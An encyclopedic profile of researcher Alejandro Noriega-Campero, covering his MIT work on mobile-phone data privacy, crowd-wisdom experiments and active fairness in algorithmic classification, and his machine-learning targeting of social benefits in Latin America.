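# Alejandro Noriega-Campero: from the MIT Media Lab to Prosperia

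## Education and research at the MIT Media Lab

Alejandro Noriega-Campero is a Mexican researcher and entrepreneur. He earned his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Media Lab in 2019 and co-founded Prosperia, a company that applies artificial intelligence to health screening and social policy. He studied how algorithms can treat some groups worse than others, then helped build algorithms for use on patients and poor households.

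Noriega-Campero is from Mexico City and is an alumnus of the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México (ITAM), according to *Alejandro Noriega*, a Data-Pop Alliance profile from his doctoral years. He has been a Fulbright Fellow since 2013. MIT awarded him a master's degree in Technology and Policy in 2015 and a PhD in Media Arts and Sciences in 2019. Alex "Sandy" Pentland, who led the Media Lab's Human Dynamics group, supervised both theses.

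Pentland's group used sensors to measure social life. According to the MIT Media Lab's *Human Dynamics*, the group aimed to explore how social networks influence business, health, governance and the spread of technology, using data from mobile phones, electronic ID badges and digital media. MIT News reported in 2014 that the group had studied subjects ranging from speed-dating sessions to entire cities. Noriega-Campero's research at MIT began with phone records and moved towards how people, and later people and machines, reach decisions together.

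### Phone records and tourists in Andorra

The Data-Pop Alliance profile lists applied projects with Global Pulse, the United Nations' big data initiative, and with the national governments of Mexico, Colombia, Andorra and Saudi Arabia. The work in Andorra included a study of tourism. The country has about 85,000 inhabitants and some 10 million visitors a year, and planners there, as elsewhere, knew about tourists mostly from small surveys. *Analysis of Tourism Dynamics and Special Events through Mobile Phone Metadata* (Leng, Winder and colleagues, 2016), which Noriega-Campero co-wrote, instead used records that Andorra Telecom had collected for billing between 2014 and 2016. Each record gave the time, the antenna, the phone's country of registration and the type of phone, but not the content of calls or messages.

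The researchers used these to measure how an event had gone. They counted visitors who had not appeared in the records before the event, and visitors who came back after it. To estimate traffic, they added up movements between phone towers, assigned them to roads and scaled the totals to match real vehicle counts. They had no data on spending, so they looked up the price of each visitor's phone on Amazon and treated it as a rough sign of income.

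Among five summer events in 2015, a world championship in trials cycling did best on most measures but appealed less to visitors with expensive phones. A mountain-bike championship attracted many newcomers, who crowded into the centre and caused severe congestion. Findings like these could help a tourism office, but several of them rest on a guess that depends on another guess. An expensive phone is weak evidence of what its owner spent in Andorra, and Leng and colleagues noted that bank transactions would measure revenue accurately. A "new" tourist might also have visited before 2014, when the records began. The study is better read as a demonstration of how such data can be used than as an assessment of the events.

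### How much privacy costs

Phone records were useful to Andorra's planners because they were detailed, but that detail also makes them dangerous to share. Phone companies usually replace each phone number with a code before sharing records. The code gives little protection against someone who already knows where a person was at a few particular times, because hardly anyone else will have been in the same places at those times.

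Noriega-Campero took up this problem in his master's thesis, *Balancing utility and privacy of high-dimensional datasets* (2015). Four known points in space and time were enough to single out more than 95% of people when locations were recorded by ZIP code and times by the hour, but fewer than 0.2% when the data showed only the district and the week. Coarser data was safer, but the ten experts he surveyed tended to find it less useful.

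He returned to the question with more data and a new measure in *Mapping the Privacy-Utility Tradeoff in Mobile Phone Data for Development* (Noriega-Campero, Rutherford and colleagues, 2018), which shares the privacy theme of his later dissertation. The team analysed a month of calls by 1.4 million people in a large metropolitan region of the developing world. They made twelve versions of the dataset with different levels of detail. The most detailed grouped calls by ZIP-code area (about 3 square kilometres) and hour, and the least detailed by municipality (about 100 square kilometres) and day.

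Their measure, the information ratio, works like this. Let *cᵢ* be the number of data points an outsider needs in order to single out person *i*, and |*dᵢ*| the number of data points the dataset holds about that person. The ratio *r* is the average of the fraction over all *n* people:

*r* = (1/*n*) Σ *cᵢ* / |*dᵢ*|

If the dataset holds 40 points about someone and 4 are enough to identify her, her ratio is 10%, and an outsider who identifies her learns the other 90%. A low ratio is bad because the outsider needs to know little about her beforehand and learns a lot.

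The ratio was 7%, or 2.6 points on average, in the most detailed version of the data and 51%, or 32 points, in the coarsest. The researchers then asked 32 experts who had taken part in a research challenge on phone data from Senegal to rate each version's usefulness from 1 to 10. The most detailed version scored 9.3 and the coarsest 4.0.

However, the experts found daily data by district and by municipality about equally useful, while the ratio was 29% for district data and 51% for municipality data. Releasing the district version would therefore give up privacy for almost no gain in usefulness. Noriega-Campero and colleagues concluded that coarsening the data was not enough on its own, and proposed tighter access for riskier data. They recommended that the company share the most revealing versions only as precomputed statistics or through systems that run approved queries, while a limited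 number of partly trusted researchers could hold the coarsest versions under non-disclosure agreements.

The privacy finding is firmer than the usefulness finding because it comes from calculations on real records. The usefulness scores are opinions about an imagined dataset, given by volunteers who already worked with such data. Nobody measured how much worse a malaria map or a transport plan became when the data got coarser.

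### The experiment on the wisdom of crowds

Pentland's group had also studied whom people copy. It analysed 10 million transactions on eToro, a trading site whose members can copy one another's trades, and found that members who drew on a wide range of strategies earned returns 30 percent better than loners or members of closed circles. Such data can't show that varied sources make people better traders, because better traders may be more likely to look for varied sources.

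In related work, Noriega-Campero and Abdullah Almaatouq, a fellow researcher at MIT, studied the "wisdom of crowds", a statistical effect. When many people guess a quantity independently, their errors partly cancel, so the average is often close to the truth. Copying can weaken this effect because it makes the errors alike. In *Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds*, Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues (2020) tested whether copying might instead help if people could choose whom to follow and could see who had done well. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, with the two men as equal first authors. Noriega-Campero helped design and run the experiments and developed the simulation.

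The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, and put them in groups of 12. In each of 20 rounds, participants looked at a scatter plot and guessed the correlation, here a number from 0 to 1 for how closely the points follow a line. Accurate guesses earned more money. Everyone in a group had a plot with the same true correlation, but some plots were clean and others had few points, outliers or a curve, and participants didn't know who had the clean ones. After round 10, the researchers changed who got which kind of plot, so a group's best guesser might become one of its worst.

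The first experiment, with 719 people, varied the network. Some participants worked alone, some saw the guesses of three fixed neighbours, and some could choose up to three people to follow and change them every round. In the second experiment, with 702 people, everyone except a solo group could choose whom to follow. This experiment varied the feedback, with participants shown no scores, only their own score, or everyone's scores. In each round people guessed alone first, then saw their neighbours' answers and could revise their own.

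The table gives the reduction in error for each comparison. The "adapted" rounds are 6 to 10 and 16 to 20, after groups had time to adjust.

| Comparison | Individual error, all rounds | Group error, all rounds | Individual error, adapted rounds | Group error, adapted rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen neighbours against fixed ones | 17% | 18% | 36% | 40% |
| Own score against no scores | 7% | 11% | 21% | 29% |
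| Everyone's scores against own score only | 20% | 16% | 32% | 29% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the 7% and the 11%, which could be chance.

When people could see scores, they followed the good guessers, whose influence on the group grew. This is only part of the explanation, because it would not allow the group to do better than its best member, as it did. Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues (2018) reported in *The Wisdom of the Network*, an earlier version of the paper, that in the adapted rounds the average guess of a full group with chosen neighbours had 21% less error than the best individual among people working alone. They proposed confidence as a second mechanism. People whose first guess was accurate tended to move less towards their neighbours, so good guesses kept more weight in the group's average.

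Later work has qualified these findings. In Noriega-Campero's simulation, agents revise their beliefs by taking a weighted average of their own and their neighbours'. Denton, Feldman and Johannemann (2026) reanalysed the participants' actual revisions in *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions* and found that attraction to clusters of similar answers often explained them better than averaging. If nine people say 100 and one says 0, the average is 90, but a conformist says 100. The measured drops in error still stand because they come from the participants. However, the simulation is now weaker support for the claim that the result holds in other settings. Almaatouq himself, with Rahimian and other colleagues, reanalysed four datasets in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022) and argued that the shape of a network isn't enough to predict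 whether influence will help a crowd.

Judging scatter plots is also unlike making real decisions. In the 2018 version, the researchers acknowledge that laboratory results rarely carry over directly, and that practical conclusions would need experiments with other tasks, group sizes and time limits. The scoring is probably the least realistic part. Participants with feedback learned how well they had done after every round, whereas a doctor may wait years to learn whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out. The largest gains came when participants could see everyone's scores. In the simulation, as the researchers made this information noisier, the advantage shrank until the network did no better than a plain crowd.

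### The dissertation and hybrid decision systems

In his dissertation, *Human and Artificial Intelligence in Decision Systems for Social Development* (2019), Noriega-Campero moved from studying groups of people to studying hybrid decision systems, which combine human judgment with an algorithm's output to reach decisions. For example, a doctor and a program might each grade a photograph of the same eye, and the doctor might revise their grade after seeing the program's.

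The thesis abstract begins with the possibility that data and intelligent systems might bring shared prosperity, or might deepen inequality, end human agency and sacrifice the right to privacy. Part I of the thesis covers practical applications to poverty and public health, chiefly the targeting of social benefits and the early detection of diabetic blindness. Part II covers fairness and privacy, two difficulties that arise in such applications.

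The plan for the dissertation had changed somewhat. The defence notice, MIT Media Lab's *Alejandro Noriega Campero Dissertation Defense*, describes Part I as three studies that start with networks of people in controlled online experiments and end with human-AI systems in the field. The scatter-plot experiment fits the first step, but the finished abstract doesn't mention human networks. Besides Pentland, the committee had Iyad Rahwan, who directed a centre on humans and machines at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development; Esteban Moro, an associate professor at Universidad Carlos III de Madrid; and Rayid Ghani, who directed the Center for Data Science and Public Policy at the University of Chicago.

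Judging a hybrid system, or any system that sorts people into two classes, requires separating two kinds of error. Suppose 100 people take an eye test and 20 of them have a disease. If an algorithm misses 4 of the 20 ill people, its false negative rate is 20%. If it also flags 8 of the 80 healthy people, its false positive rate is 10%. Doctors more often quote the complements of these rates, which are sensitivity, the share of ill people the test catches (80%), and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears (90%).

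Whoever runs the test can usually reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other. With a lower threshold for flagging people, the algorithm might catch 19 of the 20 ill people but also flag 24 healthy ones. Adding a human also changes the balance of errors, depending on where in the process the human is involved. If a doctor reviews only the 24 people flagged at the original threshold, she may clear 6 of the 8 healthy people and, by mistake, 1 of the ill, which raises specificity to 97.5% and lowers sensitivity to 75%. She can't catch the 4 ill people the algorithm missed because she never sees their cases.

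The overall rates can also hide a difference between groups. Say that 10 of the 20 ill people are men and 10 are women, and that the algorithm misses 1 man and 3 women. The false negative rate is still 20% overall, but it is 10% for men and 30% for women. In his work on active fairness, Noriega-Campero tried to narrow such gaps by collecting more information about people who are harder to classify. He wrote the first paper on this approach with Pentland, Michiel Bakker and Bernardo Garcia-Bulle.

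Bakker earned his master's and doctorate in computer science at MIT. He is now an assistant professor there and a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, and works on AI safety and AI's effects on society, according to MIT Sloan's *Michiel Anton Bakker*. He stayed close to the theme of people and machines deciding together. Harvard SEAS's *The Habermas Machine* (2025), the announcement of a talk he gave, describes a system in which language models draft statements of common ground from group members' opinions and criticisms. *Science* published that work in October 2024. Garcia-Bulle, like Noriega-Campero, came from ITAM, where he earned a bachelor's degree in economics and a master's in computer science before starting a doctorate at MIT's Institute for Data, Systems, and Society, according to Community Jameel's *Bernardo Garcia Bulle Bueno*.

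## Active fairness: collecting more information where classification is harder

A bank can usually judge an applicant with a long credit history more accurately than one with none. If the applicants without histories come mostly from one group, the bank will misjudge members of that group more often. In *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues proposed that the decision-maker collect more information about the people who are harder to classify. Most researchers in fair classification took the available information as fixed and corrected the model or its decisions. The paper was presented at the 2019 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society.

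### Three standards that conflict

Many systems give each person a risk score, an estimated probability of being a positive case (someone who is ill, is poor or will repay a loan, depending on the task). The scores are calibrated if, for example, 30% of the people who receive a score of 30% turn out to be positive cases. This should hold within each group. Otherwise a score of 30% would correspond to different probabilities for men and women, and a judge or loan officer would have a reason to treat them differently.

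The other two standards concern errors. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined equal opportunity as equal false negative rates across groups, so that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to. Equal odds adds equal false positive rates. (The active fairness paper in one place describes equal opportunity as equal false positive rates, but its formal definition matches Hardt's.)

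Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that scores can be both calibrated and balanced in both types of error only when prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate, meaning the same share of positive cases. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) extended this result in *On Fairness and Calibration*, showing that calibrated scores can give groups parity in one type of error but not in both.

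Some arithmetic shows why. Count errors in the scores themselves, so that a healthy person with a score of 10% adds 0.1 of a false positive, and an ill person with a score of 70% adds 0.3 of a false negative. Calibrated scores add up to the number of ill people. Any score that goes to healthy people is therefore missing from ill people, and the two totals must be equal. If *μ* is the base rate, then:

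(1 − *μ*) × false positive rate = *μ* × false negative rate

When risk scores are calibrated, so that each group's scores add up to its number of ill people, equal false positive rates can lead to unequal false negative rates. Suppose one group of 100 people has 20 who are ill, another has 50, and the false positive rate, measured as the average score of healthy people, is 10% in both. In the first group, the 80 healthy people's scores add up to 8, which leaves 12 for the 20 ill people, a false negative rate of 40%. In the second, the 50 healthy people's scores add up to 5, which leaves 45 for the 50 ill people, a false negative rate of 10%.

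### Randomizing decisions, and the case against it

Before active fairness, the leading fairness methods adjusted the outputs of a classifier that had already been trained. Hardt and colleagues gave each group its own decision threshold and, where thresholds alone could not match both error rates across groups, decided some cases partly at random. Pleiss and colleagues wanted to keep calibration, so they replaced the scores of a random share of the better-predicted group with that group's average.

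Suppose the better-predicted group has a false negative rate of 20%, the other group has 30%, and 40% of the better-predicted group are positive cases. If everyone in the better-predicted group received the average score of 40%, its false negative rate would be 60%. The target of 30% is a quarter of the way from 20% to 60%, so the system must replace the real scores of a random quarter of the group with the average.

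Pleiss and colleagues proved that no calibrated alternative to their method makes fewer errors if the original classifiers can't be improved, but they disliked the method and called the result unsettling. The method failed on risk scores from the US criminal justice system, because matching the false positive rates would have required a classifier worse than one that gives everyone the average score. They concluded that the most meaningful improvement there would come from more data or better features for the group with more errors.

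Noriega-Campero and colleagues gathered three objections to randomization:

- It wastes information, because the decision-maker ignores facts it already holds.
- It is unfair within the group. The people who lose their real scores are the unlucky ones, and not those whose cases are most uncertain.
- No group gains. The worse-predicted group gets the same decisions as before, while the better-predicted group gets worse ones.

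The last objection is strong if nothing else changes, but Hardt and colleagues expected that a lender forced to give up accuracy on its best-known customers would have a reason to learn more about the others. Vredenburgh (2025) also defends the use of chance, arguing in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* that cut-offs are sometimes unfair and that a lottery would be fairer. That argument supports using lotteries to share out a benefit among people with claims to it, but gives less support to discarding information about one person to match another group's error rate.

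### Two ways to spend an information budget

Computer scientists call collecting facts one at a time "active feature acquisition". The idea was decades old by 2018 and had roots in medical diagnosis, where a doctor takes a history, orders a test and decides whether to order another. Noriega-Campero and colleagues believed they were the first to study its implications for fairness. Their decision-maker has an information budget, a limit on the average number of features it may collect per person, and can divide it in two ways.

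With group-level budgets, everyone in a group answers the same number of questions, but the number differs between groups. The decision-maker ranks the features by how much they help prediction, collects the top few for one group and more for the other, and looks for a pair of budgets at which the error rates match.

With individual budgets, the number of questions depends on the answers:

1. Collect one feature and estimate the probability that the person is a positive case.
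2. If the probability has reached an upper threshold or fallen to a lower one, stop and decide.
3. Otherwise collect another feature and estimate again.
4. If the features run out, or further answers have stopped adding much confidence, decide with what is known.

The order of the questions can be the same for everyone, or the program can choose each person's next question by estimating which answer would change the probability most.

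Both methods need a model that works with any subset of the features. The researchers used a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each sort people through a series of tests. When a tree reaches a test whose answer is missing, the program follows both branches and takes a weighted average of the results. For example, a tree might test whether a house has a dirt floor. If 30% of houses do, and 70% of those households are poor compared with 20% of the rest, the tree's initial estimate is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 20% = 35%, which changes to 70% or 20% once the household answers. The program averages the estimates of all the trees.

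In a hypothetical example, a government can ask an average of six questions per household, and half the households are urban and half rural.

| Approach | Questions, urban | Questions, rural | False negative rate, urban | False negative rate, rural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same questions for all | 6 | 6 | 15% | 25% |
| Same questions, then randomize urban decisions | 6 | 6 | 25% | 25% |
| Group-level budgets | 4 | 8 | 20% | 20% |

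Group-level budgets leave both groups better off than randomization does, but poor urban households go unrecognized more often than under the original unequal system. Active fairness answers the objection that no group gains, but it doesn't benefit every group, because with a fixed budget, asking one group more questions means asking the other fewer.

Individual budgets would not depend on whether a household is urban or rural. With thresholds of 10% and 90%, one household might reach 7% after three answers, so the questions would stop. Another might be at 55% after three answers, 72% after six and 91% after nine, when its questions would stop too, keeping the average at six questions per household.

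### Tests on four public datasets

Noriega-Campero and colleagues compared these methods with randomization on four datasets, training on 80% of the cases and testing on the other 20%. The Mexican data came from a 2016 household survey.

| Dataset | Cases | Features | What the model predicts | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican poverty | 70,305 households | 183 | Poverty (36% are poor) | Urban and rural; younger and older families |
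| Adult income | About 49,000 people | 14 | Income above $50,000 (25%) | White and non-white |
| German credit | 1,000 applicants | 24 | Creditworthiness (70%) | Below and above the mean age |
| Heart health | 906 adults | 17 | A heart condition (54%) | Below and above the mean age |

In one set of tests, on Mexican poverty and Adult income data, group-level budgets and the randomization method of Pleiss and colleagues could both achieve calibration plus parity in one type of error. The researchers then gave both methods the same information budget, the smallest with which randomization could reach equal opportunity. Group-level budgets led to substantially lower rates of both types of error for both groups.

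The other tests imposed equal odds and used the method of Hardt and colleagues as the benchmark. Varying the budget and the decision threshold gives a range of possible combinations of false positive and false negative rates for each group. Equal odds is possible where the two groups' ranges overlap. Urban households in Mexico were easier to classify than rural ones, but their ranges overlapped widely. On Mexican poverty, German credit and Heart health, both active methods made fewer errors than randomization over most of the range for the same budget, and individual budgets tended to do better than group-level ones.

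On the Adult income dataset, the ranges did not overlap, so active fairness could not achieve equal odds. Randomization can always equalize the error rates by making decisions for the better-predicted group less accurate, though they may end up no better than guesses.

The tests have other weaknesses. The researchers simulated an inquiry by gradually revealing answers already on file, so nobody had to answer a question or had the chance to refuse. A fifth of the German data is only 200 applicants, about 60 of them poor risks, spread over two age groups, so the error rates are rough. The limit on information also puts randomization at a disadvantage, because it uses up part of that limit on facts it then discards. A decision-maker that already has every feature for everyone could apply group-level budgets only by ignoring some of what it knows about the better-predicted group, which would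 waste information too.

The Mexican data, the largest and most realistic of the four datasets, may also have been a fairly easy case, because calibration and equal odds hardly conflict when base rates are close. *Beyond Reasonable Doubt* (Bakker, Tu and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up that Noriega-Campero did not co-author, reports a poverty rate of 34.9% among urban households and 36.6% among rural ones.

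### When more questions stop helping

The 2018 paper left open how far individual budgets reduce unfairness within a group. Bakker, Noriega-Campero and colleagues (2019) addressed this in *On Fairness in Budget-Constrained Decision Making*. They devised rules for when to stop collecting features, designed to give calibration and parity in one type of error. They reported that the rules also avoid unfairness within groups and can handle several protected traits at once. In *DADI*, Bakker, Riverón Valdés and colleagues (2019) trained a program by trial and reward to collect features that predict the outcome but don't reveal the person's group. They aimed for demographic parity, meaning equal rates of positive decisions across groups, rather than equal errors.

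The 2021 paper turned the stopping rule into a promise to each person. If a calibrated score is *p*, the expected error in the score is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is the same for *p* and 1 − *p*. To give everyone the same expected error *β*, the program should stop when the score reaches one of two thresholds:

½ ± ½√(1 − 2*β*)

For an expected error of 18%, the thresholds are 10% and 90%. If everyone stopped exactly at one of these thresholds, overall error rates would be equal across all groups, including groups that nobody had defined. Equal odds would follow only if the groups also had equal base rates. On the Mexican data, the program collected more features about rural households without data on which households were rural. It gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than asking everyone the same number of questions.

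This worked best when the researchers tolerated a fairly high error rate. When they demanded a low one, the useful features ran out for many people before they reached a threshold, and unfairness remained. Even with every feature, the model classified only 76.9% of urban and 74.0% of rural households correctly. The most important limit on active fairness is probably that asking more of a survey's questions won't help if none of them distinguishes poor rural households from others. Bakker and colleagues recommended that decision-makers avoid very low error targets, or delay the decision and look for better questions. They suggested adding features that matter for only a few people, which a fixed questionnaire would leave out.

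### Costs, missing data and privacy

In the 2018 tests, every feature had the same cost, though asking someone's age is much cheaper than visiting their home. Noriega-Campero and colleagues replied that the framework can accommodate different costs, and left this to later work. The 2021 paper also assumed equal costs, on the ground that realistic ones would change only the order of the questions. That seems too optimistic, because if the facts needed to decide rural cases require a visit, achieving equal error rates could cost much more than one would estimate from the number of questions.

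Research on the underlying technique has since advanced. Aronsson, Rahbar and Chehreghani (2025), in *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies*, treat it as planning a sequence of choices when part of the situation is hidden. The 2018 program looked only one question ahead, so it could miss pairs of facts that are informative only together, such as income and family size. Meng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher*, obtained 90% of the attainable gain in accuracy for under a quarter of the cost on medical and benchmark data. Such methods lower the cost of asking extra questions, but a gain in overall accuracy can still leave one group with more errors than another.

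Another limit is that the 2018 method learns from complete records, so a government would have to give the long questionnaire to a sample of households before it could use a short one on the rest. Noriega-Campero and colleagues acknowledged this and proposed learning from partial records as a next step. Meng and colleagues' system has a similar limit, because they train it on values that it won't have in use. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives ways to estimate how well a questioning policy performs when the records have gaps, which helps with testing a policy but not with training one.

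Extra questions also reduce people's privacy, the subject of Noriega-Campero's earlier work on phone records. In 2018 he and his co-authors said future versions should take this loss into account. Bakker and colleagues warned in 2021 that the burden could fall on minority communities that already face too much policing. But they argued that their program collects only what it needs to reach a set level of confidence, in keeping with the European Union's rule that organizations limit personal data to what is necessary. They also suggested that a trusted third party could hold the data and pass on only the decision.

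Their reply holds when the alternative is a system that collects everything about everyone, but it is weaker when the alternative asks everyone the same six questions. Active fairness then requires some people to give up more privacy so that error rates match, and they are likely to be people institutions already know little about.

### Is equal error the right goal?

Other researchers have considered fairness earlier, when choosing the data a model learns from. In *Fair Active Learning*, Anahideh, Asudeh and Thirumuruganathan (2020) selected which past cases to label and improved demographic parity without a major loss of accuracy. In *FairBED*, Hedman, Alger and colleagues (2026) favoured observations that reveal much about the outcome and little about its link to a sensitive trait. Models trained on those data offered better trade-offs between fairness and accuracy than models trained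 on randomly collected data. These results support the general idea of considering fairness while collecting information, but neither study tested whether asking the person being assessed more questions makes errors more equal.

In *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition*, Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2019) challenged the goal of equalizing error rates. They agreed that a decision-maker should pay to learn more about some people, but pointed to earlier findings that forcing error rates to match can harm the groups it is meant to protect. They would instead maximize the total benefit to society, with a guaranteed minimum for each group if policymakers want one. The decision-maker would then investigate people close to the cut-off, for whom a new fact could change the decision.

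In their example, a lender has $2,000 and 13 applicants. A loan costs $400 and a background check $50. Five applicants have credit histories, and a loan to any of them produces a benefit of $750. The other eight have no history. A loan to any of them is equally likely to produce $1,000 or nothing, and the lender can find out which only by running a check. Without checks, the lender makes five loans to the people with histories, for a benefit of $3,750. If it checks the other eight, it can afford only four loans, but it can expect to find four good applicants, for a benefit of $4,000.

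The same $2,000 pays for both the checks and the loans. Noriega-Campero and colleagues set a separate budget for information, so their tests could not show when asking another question is worth less than the help it would replace. Cai and colleagues noted that governments face the same trade-off with subsidies in countries where much work is informal and household wealth is hard to verify.

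## Choosing who receives social benefits in Latin America

Many poor households in Latin America have no payslip or tax record because they live on informal work. A government that wants to pay benefits only to the poor therefore has to estimate which households are poor. The most common tool is a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's poverty from traits an interviewer can observe or ask about, such as the adults' schooling or whether it has a refrigerator. In the last years of his doctorate, Noriega-Campero began working with governments to replace these formulas with machine-learning models.

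### How a proxy means test works

*Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), which builds on his work, describes the usual procedure. Statisticians take a large household survey that records both income and observable traits, and look for the combination of traits that best predicts income. Officials then collect the same traits from everyone who might need help. A hypothetical formula for monthly income per person might be:

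$90 + $40 if an adult finished secondary school + $25 if there is a refrigerator − $10 for each child

With a poverty line of $100, a family with a refrigerator, three children and no secondary schooling has an estimated income of $85 and qualifies. A family with a refrigerator, one child and secondary schooling has an estimated income of $145 and doesn't qualify, even if its only earner lost her job last month and the family now lives on $60.

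Colombia's system, SISBEN, holds data on about 25 million people, close to half the population, as Beuermann, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) report in *Shooting a Moving Target*. Municipalities survey every family in poor areas, and families elsewhere can ask for a visit. The National Planning Department turns the answers into a score from 0 to 100. In *Experimenting with Poverty*, written for the Colombian foundation Karisma, Lopez (2020) counted 18 national programmes that used the score, each with its own rules on who could apply.

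Two errors measure how well such a system works:

exclusion error = poor households left out ÷ all poor households

inclusion error = beneficiaries who are not poor ÷ all beneficiaries

Noriega-Campero and his co-authors used these formulas, and *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* (2025), a study of Indonesia, adopted them. Exclusion error is the same as the false negative rate. Inclusion error differs from the false positive rate because its denominator is all beneficiaries rather than all non-poor people.

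If there are exactly as many places as poor households, the two errors must be equal. Each poor household that misses out leaves a place for one that isn't poor, so both fractions have the same numerator and denominator. With fewer places, the errors differ. *AllotNet* (2026) includes a 2016 dataset from Kismayo, Somalia, with 373 households in the worst phases of a food-security scale. Selecting 15% of all households missed 62% of the 373, while about 19% of the places went to other households. With 373 places, both errors were 35%. A government can therefore reduce exclusion by adding places, so a fair comparison of two formulas has to keep the number of places fixed.

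### Nearly a million more people

Noriega-Campero's main study of the subject is *Algorithmic Targeting of Social Policies*, which he wrote with Garcia-Bulle, Bakker, Pentland, Luis Fernando Cantú and Luis Tejerina of the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB). They presented it in 2020 at FAT*, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The study followed a year-long engagement in Colombia and Costa Rica. The team estimated that machine-learning models could extend coverage to nearly a million more poor people without extra spending.

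The older formulas give each trait a fixed value, like the $25 above for a refrigerator. In a machine-learning model, the value can depend on other traits, so that a refrigerator counts for more in a village where few families own one.

*Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, a World Bank book by Grosh, Leite and colleagues (2022), reports that inclusion and exclusion errors fell from around 30% to 24% in Costa Rica and from around 38% to 28% in Colombia.

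If 1,000 Colombian households were poor and a program had 1,000 places, the old formula would give 620 places to poor households and 380 to households that aren't poor. The new model would give 720 to poor households and 280 to others at the same cost, though 280 poor households would still get nothing. Some of the families who lose their places may be only slightly better off than those who gain them, because Beuermann and colleagues cite an estimate that 35% of Colombian households are above the poverty line but could easily fall below it.

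People close to the project have given other figures. Pentland (2021) reported in the slides *tax data for social good* that both errors fell by 21% in Colombia. *Toma de decisiones basadas en evidencia para la Protección Social*, a May 2020 project plan by IDB Lab, the IDB's innovation arm, gave figures for three countries. The table converts the World Bank's numbers into proportional falls to make them comparable.

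| Account | Colombia | Costa Rica | Panama | More poor people included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDB Lab | 18% | 39% | 25% | Almost a million in the three countries |
| Pentland | 21% | – | – | 920,000 in Colombia |
| Grosh and colleagues | 26% | 20% | – | – |

The accounts disagree about which country gained more, perhaps because they rely on different versions of the models or different poverty lines. None of the three is an independent check, since Grosh and colleagues drew on the 2020 study, Pentland co-wrote that study, and Tejerina was on IDB Lab's project team.

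These figures also cover only classification errors. AIR's *Improving Access to Cash Transfers in Brazil, Colombia, and Mexico* (2026) reports, based on national household surveys, that 69% of the eligible population in Colombia and 75% in Mexico are excluded from national cash transfers. A better formula does not help a family that has the right score but gets nothing because the programme has run out of money or because the family never applied.

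### Better models or better data?

Grosh and colleagues think machine learning offers modest improvements when it uses the standard survey questions, and that new data are likely to matter more. They call the Costa Rican improvement significant but not enough to satisfy critics of proxy means tests. They consider measuring income directly more accurate where a government can do it.

Evidence from Africa supports them. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) compares ordinary regression with XGBoost, a popular machine-learning method, on the same data from nine countries. XGBoost explained slightly more of the variation between households than regression did in four countries and slightly less in the other five. In Nigeria, XGBoost explained 47.7% and regression 48.1%.

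The Colombian gain therefore probably comes largely from the new model's input data. This fits the finding on active fairness that extra questions help only if the answers distinguish poor households from others.

### Who decides what is fair

The average error can fall while the gap between groups widens. Suppose half of a country's poor households are urban and half rural. If exclusion error falls from 30% to 16% in the cities and from 46% to 40% in the countryside, both groups are better off, and the average falls from 38% to 28%, as it did in Colombia. But the gap between the two groups grows from 16 points to 24.

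The numbers in that example are invented, but the 2020 study found disparities between population subgroups under both the existing formulas and the new models. These disparities appeared wherever the designers had not explicitly required parity. Designers could narrow a gap like the one in the example by admitting rural households at a slightly higher estimated income, but with a fixed number of places, some poor urban households would then lose theirs.

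The team found no settled answer to whether that is worth doing, which isn't a technical question. The people they interviewed at local social institutions disagreed about whom to put first and what would count as fair.

Noriega-Campero and his co-authors left the choice of standard to each institution. They proposed a decision-support platform on which institutions could set their own priorities and design their own targeting rules, an arrangement they called distributed governance. A nutrition programme might give priority to not missing families with small children, while a housing programme that can afford few houses might focus more on reducing inclusion error.

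Noriega-Campero's clearest public position on who should decide what an algorithm optimizes is that engineers should supply predictions and show the trade-offs, and the institutions that run the programmes should choose. Colombia's programmes already set their own cut-offs, but they all use the same score and so inherit its errors. The platform would also let them adjust the rule.

The authors' interviews reveal a weakness in the proposal. If institutions disagree about fairness, each can follow a rule it considers fair and the same family can still qualify under none of them, so somebody would have to look at the combined result.

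It also gives no obvious role to the people being scored. Lopez called SISBEN a "black box". When Karisma asked how the latest version predicted people's capacity to earn income, the planning department refused to explain, arguing that disclosure could endanger the country's financial stability and help people cheat. CHRGJ's *Chosen by a Secret Algorithm* raised a similar concern about Colombia's pandemic payments, which reached 2.9 million people in two weeks. The speed won praise, but CHRGJ saw a move away from political participation and from the idea that people have a right to support.

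A platform that only officials can use would not answer these objections, though explanations might partly answer them. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* adds a layer to the poverty model that explains individual estimates, and Grosh and colleagues reproduce a chart that gives this kind of explanation. It shows where a household falls relative to the eligibility threshold and how much its jobs, assets, services and family structure contribute to that position. A social worker could use the chart to spot a wrong entry, but the family would still have no say in what the model was built to achieve.

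### From simulations to government systems

The 2020 study's figure of a million people is an estimate of what could happen, and it is harder to establish how much of it did happen. Colombia was still testing the approach in July 2019, according to The Innovator's *Mission Driven Tech* (2019). Noriega-Campero had just held a four-day workshop for officials there and described the first results as promising. He said that across Latin America 35% of recipients didn't belong in the programmes, more than 35% of those in need received nothing, and governments didn't know which people these were.

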